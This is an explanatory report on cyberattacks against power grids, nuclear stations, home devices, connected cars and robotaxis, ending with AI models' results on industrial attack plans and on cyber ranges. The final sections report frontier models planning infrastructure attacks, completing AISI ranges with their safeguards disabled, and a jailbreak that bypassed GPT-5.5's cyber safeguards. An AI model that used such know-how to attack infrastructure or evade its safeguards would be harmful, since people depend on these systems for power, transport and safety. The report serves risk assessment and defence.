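At the farms, the attackers reached the substations that join each site to the grid. Many of the devices there still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto most of the remote terminal units, which report to the grid operator and pass on its commands. The units then restarted endlessly. Some units could have checked whether new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched that feature on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it anyway.

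The turbines and panels could keep generating without these units. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation also, but found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

At the large plant, suspicious activity went back to March 2025, though investigators could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. Antivirus software did not detect the file-destroying program, but a second security product detected changes to its decoy files and halted the damage on more than 100 machines.

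The only evidence of AI in the campaign comes from the manufacturing company. CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written the function that overwrote files in the destructive script, because its style differed from the rest of the script and its comments made no sense. The function overwrote about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file. The script still worked, so the mistake may not have mattered much. AI does not seem to have given these attackers any ability they lacked.

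The attack on the smaller plant was more worrying. The attackers entered through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment. The network let any connected device contact any other, including a controller at the plant with a default password. The attackers explored the plant for a week. On the morning of 29 December, they stopped several programmable logic controllers and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them.

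Operators reset the controllers and reloaded the control logic from backups, starting at about 7:30. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Staff at first thought that maintenance contractors had made a mistake, but good backups let them restore the controllers without knowing who was responsible. The plant reported the event only for information, and CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. If CERT Polska had accepted the plant's explanation, nobody would have counted the event as an attack.

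CERT Polska attributed the campaign to Static Tundra, also known as Berserk Bear. According to The Hacker News (2026), analysts link that group to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence. ESET named Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit widely held responsible for the Ukrainian outages. Both attributions point to Russia, and which group was responsible matters less to defenders than the default passwords.

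### Why nuclear stations are different

A nuclear station has a reactor protection system that is separate from the computers that run the plant day to day. It typically has four sets of sensors and shuts the reactor down if any two of them detect a dangerous condition. In a common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If an intruder cuts power to the magnets, the rods fall and stop the chain reaction, just as they would in a normal shutdown. Many older stations use relays and analogue circuits for this protection, with no software. Newer stations often use digital systems, which their designers try to isolate with links that let data out but not in.

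Malware and network faults have nevertheless reached other parts of nuclear sites.

| Station | What happened | What kept working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio, 2003 | A worm entered through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours | Analogue instruments; the reactor was already offline for repairs |
| Browns Ferry, Alabama, 2006 | Pump controllers failed, probably because of heavy traffic on the plant network; nobody found an attack | Operators shut the reactor down safely by hand |
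| Gundremmingen, Germany, 2016 | Staff found old malware on a computer associated with fuel-handling equipment and on USB drives | The reactor controls; the infected computer had no internet connection |
| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | Spyware infected a computer on the administrative network | The plant systems, according to the operator |

None of these incidents reached the reactor protection system. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at an enrichment plant, which has no reactor. Operators have an interest in reassuring the public, so their statements deserve some caution, but a reactor accident would be very hard to hide.

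Browns Ferry comes closest to the accident that an AI agent might cause by crashing controllers while trying to list them.

A reactor remains dangerous after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 MW of heat, this decay heat is roughly 180 MW just after shutdown, 30 MW an hour later and 15 MW after a day. Most existing reactors need electric pumps to remove it. If the grid fails, diesel generators on the site power the pumps. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami then flooded most of the generators. Attackers who black out a region therefore remove one layer of a nuclear station's protection without attacking the station itself, but the diesel generators would also have to fail before the fuel was in danger.

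### What Mirai took over

A large power station is hard to attack because its owners know it is a target, but nobody guards a connected water heater as carefully. In 2016, the Mirai malware took control of about 600,000 poorly guarded devices within a few months, according to *BlackIoT*, a study of attacks on electricity demand (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018). Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, which they had done partly to knock rival game servers offline.

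Mirai directed floods of junk traffic at chosen targets. In October 2016 one such flood hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach. The hijacked cameras and routers mostly kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice.

Mirai could use every device in the same way because all of them could send data, but hardly any could do physical harm. If each of the 600,000 devices used 10 watts, switching them all on at once would add 6 MW to electricity demand, too little to disrupt any national grid. If they had all been 5 kW water heaters, they would have added 3 GW. Grid operators in continental Europe keep fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of generation of that size. The heaters would all have to be on the European grid to add that much to its demand, whereas Mirai's devices were scattered around the world.

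### How a grid keeps its frequency

Grids store very little electricity, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. In most countries the current alternates 50 times a second, or 50 Hz, and the big generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the extra energy comes from their spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up.

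The inertia constant measures how much energy the rotors hold, expressed as the number of seconds for which they could supply the grid's full load. For example, a 50 GW grid with a constant of 5 seconds stores 250 gigawatt-seconds. If a power station fails and leaves a gap of 1 GW, the rotors lose 1/250, or 0.4%, of their energy in the first second. Energy depends on the square of speed, so a small loss of energy reduces the speed by half that percentage, here 0.2%. For a 50 Hz grid this is 0.1 Hz. The general formula is:

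initial drift = frequency × imbalance ÷ (2 × inertia constant × size of grid)

= 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 5 × 50) = 0.1 Hz per second

At that rate the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 10 seconds. In Europe, automatic equipment starts cutting off some customers at about that level to save the rest of the grid. Soltan and colleagues cite European guidance that a blackout is hard to avoid below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz.

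Normally the reserves act first. Generators with spare capacity detect the falling frequency and increase their output within seconds. Suppose they close the 1 GW gap steadily over 10 seconds. The average gap over that time is half the original, so the frequency falls by only 0.5 Hz and levels off at 49.5 Hz. Over the next few minutes, operators bring in more generation to return the frequency to 50 Hz.

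With half the inertia and the same reserves, the frequency would initially fall at 0.2 Hz per second and reach a low of 49 Hz, where customers begin to lose power. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotor, so replacing conventional power stations with them reduces inertia unless operators compensate. But batteries can respond much faster than a steam turbine, so a grid with many well-controlled batteries may be steadier than one without them.

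### Simulated attacks with household appliances

A sudden extra gigawatt of demand has the same initial effect on grid frequency as a lost gigawatt of supply. An attacker could in principle create that demand by switching on a million air conditioners at 1 kW each or 200,000 water heaters at 5 kW each. Soltan and colleagues simulated such attacks on models of real grids.

The first set of simulations used a simplified model of the western American grid. Raising demand by 30% disconnected all the generators within 10 seconds. That increase would take an estimated 90,000 or so air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters, but the model had a total demand of only 315 MW. In a grid with a demand of 100 GW, the same percentage increase would take 30 million air conditioners or 6 million water heaters.

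Their second kind of attack needed far fewer devices because it overloaded power lines. Operators cannot simply direct electricity along the lines with spare capacity, because physical laws determine how it spreads across the network. When a line carries too much, protective equipment disconnects it and its load moves to other lines, which may then fail too. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of the load. Raising demand that much would take about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households.

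The result depended heavily on the state of the grid. The same 1% rise in demand in a model of the 2004 Polish grid disconnected one line and left nobody without power. Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully include the automatic measures that grids use to contain a failure, so they described the cascades as possibly the worst case. They also noted that many air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce.

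Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise with those protections, using a model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. When the frequency fell, their simulation cut off selected customers before the generators began to disconnect. It also gave overloaded lines a realistic delay before they disconnected, since a line can usually carry a slight overload for a while.

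The attacks that caused blackouts in the earlier study did not cause one here, so the team designed stronger ones. The most powerful, which used more than 8 million air conditioners, could split the grid into separate islands or force it to cut off some customers, but most of the grid stayed up. This study is more convincing on frequency because it modelled a much larger grid and the equipment that would respond to such attacks.

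In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) later found a weakness in that reassuring result by simulating attacks on a 39-node model of the New England grid. When hijacked devices switched on across the whole grid, no more than about 4% of attacks caused a blackout, even with 500,000 devices. Attacks concentrated on three neighbouring areas caused blackouts much more often, but only if the attacker chose the right areas. Of 9,139 possible combinations, five or six gave a reasonable chance of success, so an attacker choosing at random would have about a 0.055% chance of picking one of the best.

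The concentrated attacks worked because the grid's emergency response spread power cuts evenly across the grid. Cutting off customers in one region does little for a severe shortage in another if the lines between them can't carry enough power. Shekari and colleagues also found that changing how the grid chose which customers to cut off made the attacks less likely to succeed. An attacker would need to know the grid's layout and current condition. AI might help with the analysis, but it would not give the attacker control of hundreds of thousands of heaters in the right three places.

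On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Voltage rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. Automatic protection cut off customers as designed but could not stop the collapse. Still, most people had power again within a day, while Huang and colleagues expect a restart to take several days.

Deliberate power cuts can protect a grid but still kill people if they last long enough, for example by leaving homes without heat. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas operators cut off millions of homes to prevent the whole grid from failing, and some had no power for days. The state counted 246 deaths associated with the storm, though not all of them came from the power cuts.

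### Solar inverters and home batteries

Since those appliance studies began, millions of households have installed solar inverters, which are better suited to disturbing a grid than the appliances were. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Its software controls how it responds when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. Like smart thermostats, most home inverters stay connected to the maker's server, and many accept updates and new settings through it.

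Reuters reported in 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were affected. Nobody reported an effect on the grid, but the episode suggests that a company can switch off equipment in homes on another continent.

Two studies from 2025 estimated how much solar capacity an attacker would need to control to disrupt Europe's grid. The consultancy DNV, working for the trade association SolarPower Europe, found that compromising 3 GW could seriously affect the grid and that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over that amount. The security vendor Forescout reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three inverter makers. It calculated that an attacker controlling 4.5 GW, less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 GW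 of solar capacity, could push the grid's frequency down to 49 Hz.

That percentage makes the attack look a little easier than it would be. The 4.5 GW has to be producing power when the attacker switches it off, so the attack would do nothing at night. If panels were running at 60% of their capacity on a sunny afternoon, the attacker would need to control about 7.5 GW of capacity. Reaching 49 Hz would also trigger power cuts to some customers rather than a continent-wide blackout. Still, an attacker who broke into a large manufacturer's server might control enough inverters without having to hack each home separately, which is the hardest part of the appliance attacks.

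Home batteries can shift the balance between supply and demand in either direction. A battery that switches from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW, so 100,000 of them could cause a swing of 1 GW. Germany alone had well over a million home batteries by 2025. Companies already pool thousands of them and trade their power on electricity markets. If one AI system controlled such a pool and misread the market, its valid commands could make all the batteries switch direction together, without an attacker. Limiting how fast the pool may change its output would help against both such mistakes and deliberate attacks.

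### Could one program strike everywhere at once?

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger raised the possibility of a catastrophe much larger than a regional blackout, in which malicious software using AI takes over many kinds of connected machines and turns them against people at the same time. The best argument for taking this seriously is that seemingly unrelated devices often depend on the same software or server.

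The CrowdStrike outage showed how widely one fault can spread through shared software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some emergency call centres had trouble answering calls. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines had to be repaired in person. If all 8.5 million had needed a 15-minute repair, the work would have taken about 266,000 eight-hour working days.

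Attackers have done something similar on purpose. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used the management network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, to disable tens of thousands of modems across Europe. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring and control. The turbines kept generating power, as the Polish ones did nearly four years later.

In both events, a single message or program disabled many nearly identical machines in the same simple way. Making different kinds of machines do something dangerous is much harder, because the attacker needs separate knowledge of each kind. A command that overheats a refrigerator would not work on a pacemaker or a water valve. The danger also depends on where a machine is, since a car accelerating in an empty garage is less dangerous than one accelerating on a motorway.

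In Poland, even modest variety among devices caused the attackers a lot of trouble. They used different methods for different makes of controller. Operator computers with an unexpected password survived. At the smaller heating plant, the attackers failed to connect to some motor drives because they had the wrong connection details. At the farms, their partly automated attack went through the devices in order, and if it failed at one, it did not reach the later ones in that part of the network.

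AI could weaken this protection more than any other. The Polish program stopped when it reached an unfamiliar controller, but a capable agent could read the controller's manual and try another approach. US agencies believe that AI has made it much quicker to write scripts for Siemens controllers. If agents could adapt reliably to hundreds of makes of controller, variety would slow an attack much less. They would still have to learn how each industrial process behaves, and a failed experiment on thousands of live devices would alert many people.

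A mass attack that disables equipment therefore seems far more plausible than one that coordinates it to kill people. The number of deaths would depend largely on how long essential services stayed down. Ukraine's engineers restored power within hours because they had a limited number of substations to visit and could operate the equipment by hand. If an attack disabled the controls at 3,000 substations and a country had 100 crews, each able to restore five a day, the last customers would wait six days. Most people would manage in mild weather, but hundreds could die in a freeze like the one in Texas.

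## Cars and other vehicles

Car makers, like the makers of solar inverters, can send commands and updates to equipment they sold years ago. A car weighs more than a tonne and covers 30 metres a second on a motorway, so a false command at the wrong moment could kill someone almost at once. Researchers have remotely cut a car's engine and disabled its brakes. Many of the flaws they have found more recently are in car makers' servers. An attacker who used these flaws could reach far more cars but would have much less control over how each one moves.

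### The network inside a car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). One runs the engine, another the brakes, and others the airbags, windows and radio. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cited an estimate that a luxury car had up to 70 ECUs and tens of millions of lines of code.

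A car's electronic control units exchange messages over shared wiring, usually a controller area network (CAN). *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) describes CAN as a broadcast system, in which every unit receives every message. Each message starts with a number that identifies its type, but traditionally carries no proof of who sent it. An intruder who takes over one unit can therefore send messages under another unit's number, and the other units will accept them as genuine.

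Sharing the wiring saves cable and allows useful features, such as a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up and seat belts that tighten just before a crash. But shared wiring may also let a compromised radio send messages to the brakes.

Many cars therefore have a gateway, a computer that joins the internal networks and copies only approved messages between them. It can pass the car's speed to the radio and block any brake command from the radio. This segmentation fails if an intruder rewrites the gateway's software.

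A car can receive outside messages through several parts. Mechanics plug diagnostic tools into a port that US rules require, and phones connect by Bluetooth. The telematics unit links the car to its maker over the mobile network, so the car can call for help after a crash or unlock its doors when the owner taps an app. Many newer cars also download software this way.

### The studies of 2010, 2011 and 2015

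For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested a complete car. With a computer attached to the car's internal network, they could override the driver and apply individual brakes or prevent them from working. Critics replied that anyone who can get inside a car can also cut the brake lines.

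The team accepted the criticism and looked for ways to break into a car without touching it. Checkoway and colleagues examined one mass-produced sedan and found usable flaws in every kind of access they considered, including mechanics' equipment, a music disc, Bluetooth and the mobile network. Each flaw gave them control of the car. They also showed that an intruder could steal the car, track it or listen to the people inside from far away. One infected mechanic's computer at a dealership could attack every car that came in for service. The team did not test how well its attacks would work on other models.

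In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a 2014 Jeep Cherokee as it travelled along an elevated freeway in St. Louis, according to Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*. They gained access through the entertainment system, and SecurityWeek reported that they could shut off the engine and disable the brakes. However, they could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

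Three days after the pair went public, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), a letter from the US road safety regulator, said the flaw increased the risk of a crash. The company maintained that it had found no safety defect, but the regulator disagreed. In September the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles, according to Fortune (2015).

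The mobile carrier quickly protected many of the cars by closing the opening through which strangers could reach them. NHTSA warned that this might not cover every vehicle or every way in, so the cars also needed new software, which owners could install from a USB drive or have a dealer install. By late October 2015, three months after the demonstration, the company had dealt with 38% of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). More than 800,000 vehicles still had the old software at that point. The share dealt with reached 68% in January 2016 and nearly 99% in July 2017, which is a very good result for a recall.

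### Flaws in the makers' servers

A connected car normally gets its owner's commands through the maker's server, which checks that the sender is authorized to control the car. A mistake in that check can expose every connected car of a brand, even if the software in the cars has no flaws. In 2023, security researcher Sam Curry and six colleagues reported flaws in connected services that exposed cars from 16 makers to data leaks and remote control, according to SecurityWeek.

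In *Hacking Kia*, Curry describes a tool that let his team send commands to a car about 30 seconds after entering its number plate. They could also add themselves as a second user without the owner noticing. The flaw affected millions of cars until Kia fixed it in mid-August 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Millions of Kia Vehicles Open to Remote Hacks via License Plate*.

In November 2024 Curry and another researcher, Shubham Shah, got into a website that Subaru's staff used to manage its connected cars. Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that this gave them access to those cars across the United States, Canada and Japan. He looked up a year of his mother's journeys, with each location accurate to within 5 metres. The pair also unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. Curry pointed out that employees need broad access for their ordinary work, so an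 intruder using an employee's account may not set off any alarm.

Shah and Curry published similar findings about two unnamed carmakers in November 2026. Both carmakers had kept the default password for an administration console on their login servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*. The researchers took over a test account and started the car. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* reports that they had the same remote control over the car as the owner's app.

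After his own attempts to get past one barrier had failed, Shah used an OpenAI model to examine the login software's source code, according to TecnoAndroid's *Auto connesse*, an Italian news report. He was already an expert, so this is little evidence of what a novice could do. But carmakers' servers run ordinary web software, and language models' training data probably includes much more of that than of the messages sent inside any particular car. AI is therefore likely to help attackers more with breaking into those servers than with tampering with a car's brakes.

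The table compares these flaws with one in the Volkswagen ID.4, described in Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. The Volkswagen flaw was in the car itself, and to exploit it an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range and trick someone into accepting a connection.

| Case | What an intruder could do | Repair | Malicious use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kia, 2024 | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop cars; use cameras on some models | Done by mid-August 2024 | None, according to Kia |
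| Subaru, 2024 | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop cars; read a year of locations | About 16 hours after the report | None, according to Curry |
| Two unnamed makers, 2026 | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop cars; sound the horn | About two hours after the report | The researchers reported none |
| Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | Track the car, record a conversation, change the heating, move the wipers and sunroof | Updates still going out 18 months later | No public reports |

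Makers can fix a flaw in the servers they run within hours, but a flaw in the car's software requires an update to every affected car. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* says the makers fixed the 2026 server flaws quickly, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah did not say whether a separate set of flaws in one maker's Australian system had been fixed.

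### Unlocking a car and controlling its motion

The published accounts of these server flaws do not describe anyone steering or braking a moving car. El Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*, an Egyptian news report, states that the 2026 flaws gave no control over steering, brakes or acceleration while driving. Headlines about starting and stopping cars can mislead, because in most such services the app can start a parked car's engine and switch it off again, but nobody can drive the car away without the key.

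These functions can still lead to injury. A stalker could use the location history to find a victim, and an engine started remotely in a closed garage can fill it with carbon monoxide, although many makers limit how long the engine will run. Makers can also offer more functions, such as remote disabling, which Checkoway and colleagues listed among the anti-theft services already on sale in 2011. A flaw in a server that can disable cars may let a stranger disable them too.

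A command that brakes a car hard is much more dangerous than one that cuts its engine. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 30 metres apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If an intruder cuts the first car's engine, it might lose 1 metre per second of speed every second. The gap then shrinks by only about a metre before the second driver reacts. If the intruder instead applies the brakes fully, the first car might lose 8 metres per second every second:

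braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 900 ÷ 16 = about 56 metres

The second car travels 45 metres before its driver brakes and needs another 56 metres to stop, for a total of 101 metres. It has only 86 metres, the original gap plus the first car's braking distance, so it hits the first car.

In most cars, the brake pedal has a direct hydraulic link to the wheels, so the driver can still slow down if the brake computer fails. This link does not protect against every false command, because an anti-lock system must be able to release a brake when a wheel skids. In the 2010 experiments, the researchers released brakes against the driver's wishes. Most steering wheels also have a mechanical link to the road wheels. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues described steering and the parking brake as the last parts of a car not under computer control, but many cars now steer themselves within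 a lane and have electric parking brakes.

Gateways reduce the number of false messages that reach the brakes or steering, and signed updates make it harder to replace the software that controls them. A signed update carries a code that only someone with the maker's secret key can produce, and the car rejects software without it. An attacker who takes over the download channel therefore can't install their own software unless they also control the maker's signing system. Vehicle security regulations in many countries now require makers to manage these risks.

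The driver remains a strong safeguard. A driver whose engine dies can usually steer to the side of the road and switch on the hazard lights, even though the steering becomes heavier and the brakes weaker.

### The Norwegian bus test

A signature does not protect against the maker itself. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, investigated this risk in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL.

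The Yutong bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls its battery and power supply. The operator, Ruter, concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. The test also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. Norway had about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

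Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's reply that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and only for comfort, display and diagnostic functions. That could be true even if Ruter is right about what the connection would permit. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test of the buses "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", which is slightly stronger than Ruter's "in theory". The test gave no evidence of a hidden sabotage channel, and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) explains that the access was not particularly well concealed.

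Ruter could protect the Yutong bus fairly easily because all outside contact with its critical functions ran through one connection. Ruter can cut that connection, or delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. The VDL bus could not receive wireless updates, so it lacked this weakness, but someone has to update each bus in person, as with the Jeeps. Ruter wants rules in place before buses get more driver assistance and their systems become harder to separate.

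### Cars without a driver

If a driverless car has a fault, nobody is at the wheel to steer it to the side of the road. Its software often responds to trouble by stopping, which is dangerous in the middle lane of a fast road.

In spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped on an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. An intruder able to send a stop command to the fleet could strand passengers in the same way.

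A power cut had a similar effect in San Francisco in December 2025. A substation fire put out the traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless cars froze at junctions. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the company had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. City records reviewed by Fast Company and summarised in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* list nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up firefighters on their way to the burning substation.

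Waymo's remote staff can normally help a confused car, but too many cars needed them at once. For example, if 20 operators each needed five minutes to help a car, they could easily handle a few stops an hour, but with 400 cars stopped at once, the last would wait up to 100 minutes. An attack that made many cars stop and request help together could cause the same delay without interfering with their brakes.

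Waymo can take its cars off the road in time if it has warning, which an attacker would not give. On 18 November 2026, it tracked an approaching storm and reduced its Bay Area fleet before pausing the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

### Crashes and malicious attacks

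No publicly documented crash has resulted from a malicious remote attack on a vehicle. After the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no related injuries or accidents, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. The company also said nobody had ever unlawfully hacked one of its vehicles remotely in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. It had an obvious interest in making these claims, but no public evidence has contradicted them.

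In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, stopped more than 100 customers' cars from starting or set off their horns. The former employee used the dealer's web-based system for immobilising cars when customers missed payments, which could not stop a moving car. Thieves, who wanted the cars intact, have also attached devices to the internal wiring of parked cars and sent false messages to unlock and start them. This worked because the cars did not check who had sent a message, the same weakness that Koscher and colleagues had demonstrated.

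Investigators could mistake a single deliberate crash for an accident. Many cars record speed, braking and pedal position for a few seconds before a crash. If the record showed hard braking while the driver's foot was off the brake pedal, investigators might suspect a false message, but they would also have to consider a faulty sensor or a mistake by the automatic emergency braking. Even with a complete log of the car's internal messages, they might not be able to tell which unit sent the command if the messages carried no proof of their sender.

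## What AI agents have achieved in tests on industrial equipment

There is no publicly documented attack in which an AI agent damaged machinery in a working plant. In 2026, a government institute, a university team and several companies ran laboratory tests to see how close agents were to being able to do this. The models only wrote plans in some tests, attacked real controllers in others, and moved a robotic arm in one. The published success rates range from 0% to 100%, but they are hard to interpret without knowing where the models started and what counted as success.

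### Attack plans on paper

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of ten unnamed models. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, an Italian news report, lists six frontier (most advanced) models, two American open-weight models and two foreign ones. Each model received information about an industrial target, the access an attacker already had, the possible actions and a goal. It had to order the actions to reach the goal, and the researchers then checked in a simulation whether the plan would work. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, made up of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at complete plans and 576 simulated runs.

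*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three frontier models produced a working plan in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the other three did so in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. With an average of 252 attempts per model, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Their cause is unclear, because a model may score badly either by planning badly or by refusing the request. Outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out which, since Frenos did not name the models.

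Frenos also distinguished coverage (the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once) from consistency (the share of all its attempts that succeeded). If a model tries each of ten routes three times and succeeds once on each, its coverage is 100% but its consistency is only 33%. Coverage matters most to an attacker who can check plans in a simulator, while an attacker who gets a single chance at a real plant needs consistency.

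No model carried out any of the plans. Frenos said that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said that the study did not show AI finding a target or executing an attack without a person. But the software around the models was fairly simple, and Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that better tools could have improved the models' results. Frenos sells security products, so it stands to gain from alarming figures.

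### The Cooling Tower range

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks and defence. A model tested on a range has to carry out its attack with real attack software, gets real error messages, and fails if it misjudges a step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has an industrial range called Cooling Tower. The attack takes seven steps, and a model has to get through ordinary office IT before it reaches the control system.

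In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's test of attacks on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the office part of the test, so its failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got stuck at the same stage.

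By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this was the first time any model had done so, and that it did not require a new model release. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

The conditions favoured the model. It started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The range had no security staff or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real plant, an intruder who sets off alerts may lose access before reaching any controller.

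### A harder office network

AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the office and research network of a fictional company and has no industrial equipment. The results still matter for industrial plants because earlier models failed on the office IT in Cooling Tower.

The builders of the Zero Energy simulation did not deliberately include an attack route, but two OpenAI models found ways through without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours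 and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI attached many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated security software ran on the network, but nobody responded to its warnings. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He said it gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

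No Cooling Tower result for the Astra models appears to be public. They would probably do better than 3 in 10, given their performance on a harder office network. But Zero Energy contains no evidence about what they would do once they reached the controllers.

### How far open-weight models trail

The safeguards on commercial models can be bypassed with jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. Attackers who run open-weight models can avoid such safeguards altogether, so plant owners can use the time before these models catch up with commercial ones to prepare.

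In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It performed about as well as the best commercial models of February on short tasks that each tested one skill, and it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks for testing longer attacks.

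The lag can also be expressed in terms of the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months.

shortfall = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

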